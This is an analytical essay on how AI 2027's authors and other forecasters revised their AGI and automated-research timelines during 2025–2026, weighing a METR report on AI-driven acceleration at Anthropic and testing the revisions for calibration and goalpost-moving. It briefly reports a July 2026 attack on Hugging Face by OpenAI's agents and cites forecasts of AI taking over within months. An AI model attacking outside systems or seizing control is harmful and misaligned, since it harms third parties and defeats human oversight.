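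The other dates also support each other less than their similarity suggests, because most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, over about a year, and two of the methods use staff members' estimates of their own speed-up. If that year was exceptional for Anthropic, almost all of the dates are too early.

### The new forecasts

In their post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", all of the authors weighed these results and other evidence and expected the SAR to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

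Lifland's view changed the most. He wrote on X that his median for the SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028, so moving to 2027 was a much smaller change for him.

The TED-AI forecast is less certain than the SAR forecast because its range runs from clearly below 50% to clearly above it. It also relies on the model's rough conversion of research ability into general ability, which METR didn't test in its report.

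### Why the August model missed it

Less than three months earlier, the model with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive version, had given under a 4% chance of an AI-attributable acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. The authors considered changing the model's settings and structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One leading candidate for change was how the model treats coding when AI is close to the Automated Coder (AC) level.

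In the model's equations, research speeds up if AI helps more with coding, if experiments depend less on chips, or if AI has better research taste. Better taste alone can't account for the 1.7x acceleration. In the model, an AI with the median researcher's taste would replace the weaker half of the staff in choosing experiments, which would raise the company's average taste by only about 12%. Most of the acceleration has to come from coding, or from a higher limit on what extra coding can achieve with a given supply of chips.

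Kokotajlo's choice of starting point may have contributed. He had put coding uplift at 2x in August, and from there the model could hardly produce a 1.7x acceleration of all AI progress three months later. Yet Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output had already implied about 1.7x. AI's current contribution was still the hardest input to measure, as in April 2025, and this time the authors had probably set it too low.

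The model may also have been less wrong than it appears. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if much of it came from something other than AI, then AI caused less acceleration than METR's estimate suggests, and the August forecast looks more accurate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli argued that this was likely.

### The case against superintelligence in 2027

Tadepalli had looked for flaws in METR's result and ended up largely convinced by it. On 22 November, however, he wrote in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that he had become less and less comfortable with his endorsement (Tadepalli, 2026).

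Tadepalli's most important argument about the cause of the acceleration concerned chips for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thought it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to give its researchers more chips if AI had made them much more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expected extra experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help did.

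His own figure supports a weaker conclusion. A factor of 1.24 is about 31% of a doubling, since 2^0.31 ≈ 1.24, which would leave up to 69% for AI. Experiment compute would have to be much further above trend to contribute that much. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful, it is also debatable whether their contribution should count as separate from AI's. The distinction still matters for the forecast, because a company can't keep raising the share of its chips used for experiments every few months, so this part of the acceleration may not continue.

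Tadepalli also thought the staff's estimates could not be right. In his earlier analysis, he had used Greenblatt's model to show that researchers who worked seven times as fast could produce an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.6x. He later worked out that a sevenfold speed-up would also mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI models. A company in that position would be close to having an SAR, yet METR had found that people still led the research.

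When OpenAI had asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x for each researcher and between 1.10x and 1.12x for AI progress. He expected the true figures to be somewhat higher, and they probably are, because the question compared two AI systems and so left out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. The researchers also worked at a different company.

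This conflict is the hardest problem for the November forecast. Anthropic's test scores suggest that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x, but that would require a gain in staff productivity several times larger than the OpenAI survey implies. Kwa's estimate, that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive, falls in between. Only METR and Anthropic can judge whether the redacted evidence resolves the conflict.

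Google DeepMind's progress was another reason to doubt the 1.7x. Its newest Gemini models had caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although its reported results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, the company getting the most help should have pulled ahead. Tadepalli acknowledged that Anthropic might still lead with its internal models, so this evidence is only modest.

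He had a separate objection that applies to the TED-AI forecast but not to the SAR forecast. Many people who expect TED-AI to arrive late accept that AI may automate AI research. They think the step from there to general ability will be slow, because AI will need data from fields where success is hard to check and experience is slow to gather. METR studied only AI research, so its work gives people who already expected this later step to be slow no reason to change their minds. A forecast of up to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 therefore needs other support.

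### How other forecasters responded

METR's report changed the minds of several people who had expected slower progress. In 2025, Greenblatt had moved his predicted dates later. He now said he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. His colleague Shlegeris gave about a one-in-three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year.

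Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, made a forecast at least as aggressive as the authors'. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Zvi was more cautious about the date and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%.

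These forecasts are so close that choosing between them depends mostly on how much weight one gives to a single report. Part of the revision was also overdue, because Anthropic's 1.7x figure for Haiku 5.5 was public before METR's report and already suggested that progress had accelerated. METR checked the company's claim independently, added the unreleased models and estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI.

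### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

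In his response to METR, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its planned public offering, that it has crossed the threshold. It based this on the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. The statement supports METR's view of how fast the company is moving, but it isn't a second measurement of the pace in October because it also counts expected progress. Anthropic said of the implications only that it was evaluating them.

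## What other authors and forecasters did over the same period

Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, several other people who follow AI closely moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later over much of that time.

### Others who had forecast 2027

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He tends to agree with Lifland when they talk, and he couldn't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of compute won't slow algorithmic progress.

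Alexander's median is close to Lifland's, which was around mid-2033 for TED-AI that spring, but he gives a much higher chance of a very early date. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) by June 2027. AI that can do 90% of knowledge work can presumably also write code, so Lifland's chance of such AI by then should be no higher. When Alexander announced the scenario in April 2025, he put his own median in the later 2020s or early 2030s. His new median of 2034 is somewhat later, though part of the difference may come from how he now defines AGI. He also expects slower progress after AGI than the scenario describes. He gave a 25% chance that AI would go from AGI to outclassing the top human geniuses in most fields within a year, and a 50% chance within four years.

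FutureSearch's forecasters had put their median for the superhuman coder (SC) at 2033. In its October 2025 review, FutureSearch said this wait was about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Counting from April 2025, it was about two and a half times Jurkovic's estimate, but only about one and a half times Lifland's. FutureSearch gave no new median in the review. FutureSearch forecaster Dan Schwarz wrote that his own dates were earlier than the group's.

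FutureSearch also argued that the scenario was less likely if only Anthropic focused on speeding up its own research, because its safety policy made it likely to slow down at certain levels of risk. A year later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up sharply. FutureSearch had picked the right company but expected its caution to matter more than it did. Neither FutureSearch nor Alexander appears to have published new figures since METR's report.

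Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of AGI in 2027 before *AI 2027* came out. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is the claim that *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades. He now runs a hedge fund named after the essay. On 24 November 2026 he told the fund's investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

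Before the 2028 date he forecasts, he expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). He expects a superhuman automated researcher by the end of 2027. He admits that he assumed the curve behind the two percentages rather than fitting it to data. Like the AI Futures Project, he leaves out political intervention. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* quotes him as making his 2028 forecast "barring a regulatory ban".

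His reasoning starts from the same evidence as the AI Futures Project's November forecast. As 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports, he relies on METR's estimates of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. He concludes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as they used to and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. These figures fit together if algorithms and chips normally contribute half of progress each, since

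0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

He then expects 2027 to bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six. That is faster than his estimate of the current pace, so his forecast depends on progress continuing to accelerate.

Aschenbrenner has strong reasons to sound confident. His fund had just lost 65% in a quarter, and Anthropic is its largest private holding. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that he is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. His letter is therefore weak evidence that 2028 is right, but it shows that he has roughly kept to his 2024 schedule. He also makes a prediction that outsiders can check: he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027. 凤凰网 calculates that this would take about sevenfold growth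 in roughly a year. In August, the AI Futures Project had assumed growth of five to seven times a year for the leading company.

### Greenblatt's changing numbers

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts are the easiest to compare with the authors', because he gave probabilities three times for nearly the same event, the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028. He put the chance at 25% at the start of 2025 and cut it to 15% that August, as Redwood Research recorded after GPT-5's release. In April 2026 he raised it to about 26%.

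By April 2026, Greenblatt's probability was almost exactly what it had been in January 2025, but the deadline was less than three years away instead of four. His estimate therefore implied faster progress from then on. He had originally expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, because companies had already made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. After several models did better than he had expected, he predicted that progress in 2026 would be faster.

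In April Greenblatt also adopted a weaker milestone, "parity", from Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches parity in AI research when a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Human researchers might still contribute a good deal at that point, whereas under full automation, firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. Cotra's median was early 2030. Comparing the 30% with his earlier 15% slightly overstates how far he had moved, because the definition changed, as Redwood Research warns readers.

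He corrected himself in the same month. He had first given early 2031 as his median for full automation and placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through his numbers more carefully, he found that he was close to Lifland, with a slightly earlier date for the AC and a later one for TED-AI. He made early 2031 his median for parity instead, which puts full automation later. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shifted when he reconsidered them, even without new evidence. Changes of a few months in a forecaster's median may therefore mean very little.

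In March 2025, Anthropic officially predicted "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, for late 2026 or early 2027. In autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance of happening by early 2027. He also worked out that, for Anthropic to be right, AI would first have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and about 5 times as fast by September, then automate their work completely by December.

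Kwa estimated that Anthropic's researchers were about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026, which is only a little below that schedule. Capabilities were further behind. AI was supposed to succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months by September, but METR found in October that Anthropic's staff still mainly used AI as an assistant. Greenblatt had proposed that everyone count Anthropic's prediction as false if AI clearly can't do what the prediction describes by the start of July 2027.

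### A wider circle

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, published a video in January 2026 explaining why people's AGI timelines had been getting longer. By July he thought it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he says his own timelines shortened by about a year, which he considers fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028.

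He also cites Paul Christiano, who wrote in March, eight months before METR's report, that dates one to four years away were consistent with existing trends. Christiano added that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against AI transforming the world soon.

The median on Metaculus moved in the other direction. In August 2025 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in April 2027, and by July 2026 they expected it in August 2028, 16 months later. The question requires a single AI system to pass a fixed list of tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old Atari game. The date can therefore slip because nobody has built or entered a system for those tests, even if AI is becoming more capable. Comparing two forecasts can also miss changes between them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029 in August 2025 and around mid-2029 in April 2026, but in between it moved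 about a year later and then back.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A few occupations that are hard to automate could delay that date by years, but the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 15 years or more between the panel's forecast and Lifland's. The institute thought that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

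Some people who follow AI closely kept their late forecasts even after METR's report. In late November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on a podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the probability that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 as around 20% for Erdil and over 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

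| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecasts, in order | Direction | Comparable with the authors' dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), mid-2029 (April 2026) | Later, then earlier | |
| Lifland | AGI (TED-AI) | 2031 (April 2025), January 2035 (January 2026), mid-2033 (April 2026) | Later, then earlier | |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by end of 2028 | 25% (January 2025), 15% (August 2025), 26% (April 2026) | Later, then earlier | Roughly, with the SAR |
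| Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | Plausible by 2029 or 2030 (January 2026), plausible in 2028 (July 2026) | Earlier | Roughly, with the SAR, but not a median |
| Jurkovic | Over 95% of 2022's remote jobs | About 3 years away, then about 4 (July 2025) | Later | Roughly, with TED-AI |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs (the 2025 milestone may differ) | Later 2020s or early 2030s (April 2025), 2034 (June 2026) | Probably later | Roughly, with TED-AI |
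| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder (SC) | 2033 (April 2025) | No new median | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI, then superintelligence | AGI plausible by 2027 (2024), superintelligence in 2028 (November 2026) | Little change | Only loosely: different milestones, and neither date is a median |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | April 2027 (August 2025), August 2028 (July 2026) | Later | No: a fixed list of tests |
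| Expert panel | Better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) | Unknown | No: every occupation, and conditional |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (November 2026) | Unknown | No: probably a much broader milestone |

### Shared evidence and mutual influence

Shared evidence accounted for much of the change in forecasts in spring 2026, though forecasters may also have persuaded each other. Greenblatt named Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding models among his reasons, and the AI Futures Project cited Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Greenblatt had mostly changed his mind in February, two months before the project published its revision, partly because of software projects he had run himself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post thought AI had done well on such projects partly because they are easy to split up and delegate,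 but the commenter's overall forecast was not very different from Greenblatt's.

Wiblin found it impressive that time horizons were doubling every four months, but he didn't consider this a reason to change his dates because he had expected the trend to continue. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed slower growth, so the trend was one of their main reasons for changing their dates.

The forecasters also influenced each other. Alexander says he defers to the AI Futures Project, so his figures add little independent support to its forecasts. Greenblatt discussed his argument with Kokotajlo in August 2025, and that autumn he thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra for comments or discussion on his post about Anthropic. He had derived the schedule in that post by compressing AI 2027's timeline to 60% of its length. A year later, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how quickly coding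 uplift was growing. Wiblin lists the AI Futures Project's April update and one of Greenblatt's posts among his sources. The forecasters still disagreed by years about some dates, so they were not simply copying each other, but their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

By November, the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner were all relying largely on METR's report about Anthropic. Only METR and Anthropic have seen most of the evidence behind it. An error in the report would make all three forecasters' dates too early. The expert panel gave its dates of 2047 and 2050 six months before the report came out, so they are less exposed to such an error but also don't reflect METR's findings.

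## Good calibration or moving the goalposts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Measuring this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. We don't yet know the outcomes of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts of when AI will automate coding or research, so nobody can say whether those forecasts were well calibrated. But outsiders can check whether the two revised them as a good forecaster would.

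Moving the goalposts is a different fault, which means changing what a forecast was about after seeing how events are going, by substituting another event, adding a condition or choosing a new standard of success. Openly replacing one probability with another doesn't count, because people can still score the old one. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. In April 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 40% chance. Nothing he has said since can change that forecast's score, which will be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if AGI arrives in time and 0.16 if it doesn't. A sceptic who said 5% would score 0.90 or 0.0025.

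### Why the next change should be hard to predict

If you already know that next month's news will persuade you AGI is further away, you should move your date today. Averaged over all the news that might arrive, tomorrow's probability should therefore equal today's:

average of *p*(tomorrow) = *p*(today)

Statisticians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses it to test the reasoning of language models, describes it as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, the correct use of evidence to update probabilities. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that a rational agent would have included any predictable update in its previous one.

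The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to people who become much more worried about AI each time an impressive new model comes out. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely today, and can predict that the next model will frighten them, should probably be more worried already. One of the AI 2027 authors made a similar point in August 2026 in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A reader had asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had influenced their forecast, and the author replied that it hadn't, because they already expected increasingly powerful models every few months.

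The rule applies to the average change, so small changes can still be predictable if a rare large one balances them. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines someone who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years. In a typical week nothing happens and the probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. Half the time it keeps falling to zero, and half the time it jumps to 100%. AGI forecasts can behave similarly. Each quiet month should move the date slightly later, while a breakthrough could move it much earlier, so a series of small delays is not a sign of bad forecasting.

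### How much of the delay was the passage of time

If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, nine months without it don't change how much longer the wait is likely to be, so the median moves nine months later. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast roughly fits this assumption. His median of 2028, read as the middle of that year, implies a chance of about 19% a year and 44% by the end of 2027, close to the 40% he gave.

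By January 2026, AI Futures Project listed his median as December 2030, about 29 months later than before. On this assumption, the passage of time explains at most nine of those months, so at least 20 need another explanation. Lifland's median moved 42 months, of which at least 33 need another explanation.

Nine months is probably too generous, because Kokotajlo can't have thought AGI was as likely to arrive in 2025 as in 2028. If he gave it a 5% chance of arriving in those nine months, then once they passed without AGI, his median would move to the date by which he had previously given it a 52.5% chance. His forecast put the chance of AGI by the middle of 2028 ten percentage points higher than the chance by the end of 2027, so the extra 2.5 points would push his median back by about six weeks.

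Most of the delay therefore came from other causes, chiefly the corrected errors, the new model and, to a smaller extent, slower progress than the authors had expected. Correcting an error is not new evidence about AI. An ideal reasoner would have made no errors, but real forecasters can only allow for mistakes they haven't found, as Lifland did by putting his own dates later than his model's. The corrections show that the April model was unreliable, but not that he should have known how far, or in which direction, his own forecast would move.

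### Long runs in one direction

Since February 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times. If each direction were a coin flip, seven changes would include at most one reversal about 11% of the time. Leaving out the November 2025 change, which may have been just rounding, raises this to 19%. The pattern could mean that he responds to evidence in several small steps when he should take one large one, but it could easily be chance.

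Lifland's record before the scenario came out looks more predictable. His median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only 6% of the time, and the passage of time alone would have pushed his dates later. By 2024, someone who had seen only his earlier medians could reasonably have guessed that the next one would be earlier too. He had only gradually given up his rule of discounting early dates from people who work on AI. But in July 2025 he moved his median later, so a guess based on that pattern would have been wrong.

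### Whether the forecasts swung too much

People who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, become more certain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this into a test. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

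Two coin tosses show how this works. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

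The test needs the probability of one fixed event. Kokotajlo has three usable figures for AGI by the end of 2027. The second comes from Lifland, who told AXRP in early 2026 that he thought Kokotajlo "still has 20%". The third, 50%, is the midpoint of the 35 to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for all the authors together.

| Date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Uncertainty | Squared change |
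|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40% | 0.24 | |
| Early 2026 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| November 2026 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Kokotajlo changed his mind twice, for a total movement of 0.13, and ended up slightly less sure than when he began, with uncertainty up by 0.01. If his November figure was really 35%, the movement was 0.06 and uncertainty fell by 0.01. If it was 65%, the movement was 0.24 and uncertainty also fell by 0.01. In all three cases, he moved more than a rational forecaster who had learned as little about this question would on average.

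However, a single series can exceed the average by chance. Someone at 20% should later reach 50% at most 40% of the time. The event should happen in half of those cases, so if they were more common, its overall chance would be above 20%. By the same reasoning, someone at 40% should fall to 20% at most 75% of the time. A rational forecaster could therefore fall from 40% to 20% and then rise to 50% in at most 30% of cases, so swings of this size need not be irrational.

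Augenblick and Rabin's thresholds support the same conclusion. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, they prove that total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and they think the true threshold is nearer 1.31. Kokotajlo started at 40%, which makes little difference. If his probability went straight from 50% to either 0 or 100% when the deadline came, his total would be 0.38. For the more sensitive version of their test, which averages over many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 23 series like Kokotajlo's.

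The figures are also rough. Lifland was recalling Kokotajlo's number, and the November range assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the earlier figures may not. Kokotajlo also published updates between the two, in April and August. If his estimate had risen from 20% to 50% in three equal steps, the rise would have added only 0.03 to the movement instead of 0.09. Moderate excess movement is also common. Augenblick and Rabin found that predictions by over 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events moved 20% more than they should have.

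About half of Kokotajlo's drop from 40% to 20% may reflect the passage of time rather than new evidence. If the yearly chance is constant, a 40% probability in April 2025 falls to about 31% by January 2026 because less time remains before the deadline.

Nobody can run the same test on the authors' median dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that unless you know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster. The same problem arises with medians. A shift of three and a half years would be startling from someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but in December 2025 Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder (AC) spanned almost six decades.

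*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. That might explain part of the 2025 changes, when the evidence included a trial with 16 developers and a few months of time-horizon data. Outsiders can't judge whether the forecasters reacted too strongly to METR's November report, because that depends on the report's reliability, which they can't assess with the redactions.

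### What changed besides the dates

The authors have changed their main milestone twice, added a condition, and repeatedly adjusted the model's inputs. The table pairs an unfriendly reading of each change with the authors' explanation.

| Change | How a critic could read it | What the authors say | Can people still score the old forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AC replaced the superhuman coder (SC), December 2025 | They made the target easier | The two are similar, and the AC marks the full automation of coding | Yes, if the companies disclose enough |
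| The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) became the headline, November 2026 | They picked a milestone that could still fall in 2027 | Automated AI research is where the danger becomes urgent | Yes for the AC and TED-AI; the April 2025 SAR date counts only if the SC arrives in March 2027 |
| Forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, August 2026 | Any slowdown will excuse a miss | This is more informative than guessing at politics, and they had been unclear before | Only by settling what each old forecast assumed |
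| Inputs changed by judgement, throughout | They can produce whatever date they like | They were responding to evidence and tried not to look at the results first | Yes, because the published probabilities stay the same |

Replacing the SC with the AC did make the target easier, which on its own should have given earlier dates. Lifland's median still moved later, from 2030 for the SC to 2032 for the AC. Comparing those two dates therefore understates how much he changed his mind. The authors reduced this problem by also running the new model for the SC.

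The switch to the SAR obscured a change in the other direction. In August, Kokotajlo's main date was November 2027 for the AC. In November, it was 2027 for the SAR, a harder milestone. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen 2027 both times, even though his median for the SAR had moved earlier, from the end of 2028. The November post gave the old SAR date near the top, so a careful reader could see the size of the change.

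That post's title said the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", so readers may compare its forecast with AI 2027, in which the year ends with superintelligence. An SAR in December 2027 would be months behind that scenario, and it would only have to meet the looser definition that the authors now use. Citing such an SAR as proof that the scenario came true would be moving the goalposts.

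The new condition causes the most trouble for scoring. The original supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, and AI Futures Project later edited the materials to match the condition. It announced the edit, but a fair score has to use the original wording. If a slowdown delays AGI past 2027, for example, Kokotajlo's 40% from April 2025 should count as a forecast that didn't come true, unless he had already said he was assuming no slowdown.

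The authors also want a slowdown. Their November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, their forecast of an SAR in 2027 can't be scored because its condition will have failed, so they could be badly wrong about the technology without anyone finding out. This is no reason to doubt their sincerity, since people often try to prevent what they predict.

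The authors could steer the result by changing an input, even though doing so doesn't move the goalposts. The largest such change was to the chance that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which Lifland told AXRP he had raised from 45% to about 90%. By itself, this would have made his dates earlier, but the model that included it moved them years later. He said he set the strength of the effect by writing down how much harder he thought some increases in task length were than others, without knowing what growth curve his answers implied, and then fitting the curve to them. He also gave some weight to matching past data, though he felt this might be "a bit cheating" because his reasons for expecting such growth didn't depend on the past trend.

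Lifland's August changes to the two research-taste inputs, from 3.7 to 4 and from 2.1 to 2.3, are harder to check. The P-Zero results behind them were unpublished, so readers couldn't judge whether the evidence justified the new numbers.

The authors came closest to changing their standard of success when they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure public interest in AI. A reader replied that the prediction had failed in spirit as well as in letter, and that the public had barely noticed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the authors objected that the result should be compared with what AI 2027 had predicted, which was far less public awareness than the situation deserved. The objection is fair, but replacing a measure after seeing its result would still have been moving the goalposts, and the authors kept the survey in their grading.

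### The case for the authors

The authors have made their record unusually easy to check, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted to hide their mistakes. They published their medians going back to 2018, including changes that Lifland could no longer explain. On AXRP, he asked listeners to pick the parameter they thought the authors had estimated worst and write up why.

The authors' dates have also moved in both directions. In 2025 they moved to later dates, which weakened the scenario's most famous claim and made it easier to criticize. They did this even though they argue for urgent action on AI and early dates help their case. This is evidence against the idea that they choose whatever dates suit them, though it doesn't show that each change was the right size.

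In April 2026, an author from AI Futures Project commented on the LessWrong copy of the group's update, naming three kinds of evidence that would change their minds. If METR's trend became very obviously superexponential, that would mean much earlier dates. A solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be a significantly better guide than METR's trend. Revenue might also help, for example if AI for coding seemed likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. Four months later, the group added methods based on coding speed-up and revenue, both of which it had proposed before knowing what dates they would give.

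Lifland's caution about his own model also counts in their favour, but less than it seemed to in August, when his 2030 date for the SC still looked better than the April 2025 model's December 2028. Less than three months later, he expected an SAR in 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so if he is right now, the model's date was closer. It was sensible to allow for unknown errors, but he had assumed they would make the model's dates too early.

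### The case against them

In January 2026, Kokotajlo forecast AGI in late 2030. Ten months later, he and his colleagues gave it up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Each revision may have been reasonable, but together they show that his published median was a poor guide to what he would think a year later. If METR is right, his August model was also too confident about the near future, because it gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up METR reported. One such miss proves little, since events that unlikely should happen about once in 25 times, but the forecast was less than three months old at the time.

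The forecasts also depend heavily on one organisation, METR. It supplied the time horizons, the 2025 developer trial and the November report, which the authors name as the biggest single source for their latest change. They have good reason to rely on METR because it measures things that few others do. But METR's mistakes carry over into their forecasts, and people who count each revision as new independent evidence will overestimate how much the authors know.

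Lifland's ranges are so wide that very few outcomes would count strongly against him. In August he gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. A forecaster with wide ranges gets less credit for precision. Kokotajlo put 40% of his probability on the ten months before November 2027, or about 4% a month, while Lifland spread the same 40% over the 31 months before January 2030, or about 1.3% a month. Kokotajlo should therefore get much more credit if the AC arrives in autumn 2027, but he will have been badly wrong if it arrives in 2045, which Lifland allowed for.

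Lifland told AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's medians had moved later but that their most likely years had hardly changed. That distinction is legitimate for skewed forecasts, but it also means forecasters can usually find a figure that makes a revision look small.

Shared evidence had not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together by August. A reader of that month's update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, yet the gap between the two men had not narrowed. It had grown relative to the time remaining. One author replied that ratios can mislead, since medians of one day and ten days would call for similar action, but he agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning". Another said it was increasingly causing him angst. They worked on the same model and saw most of the same evidence, so the gap came mainly from differences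 in judgement, and at least one of them was probably trusting his own too much. Only METR's report brought both to 2027 for the SAR.

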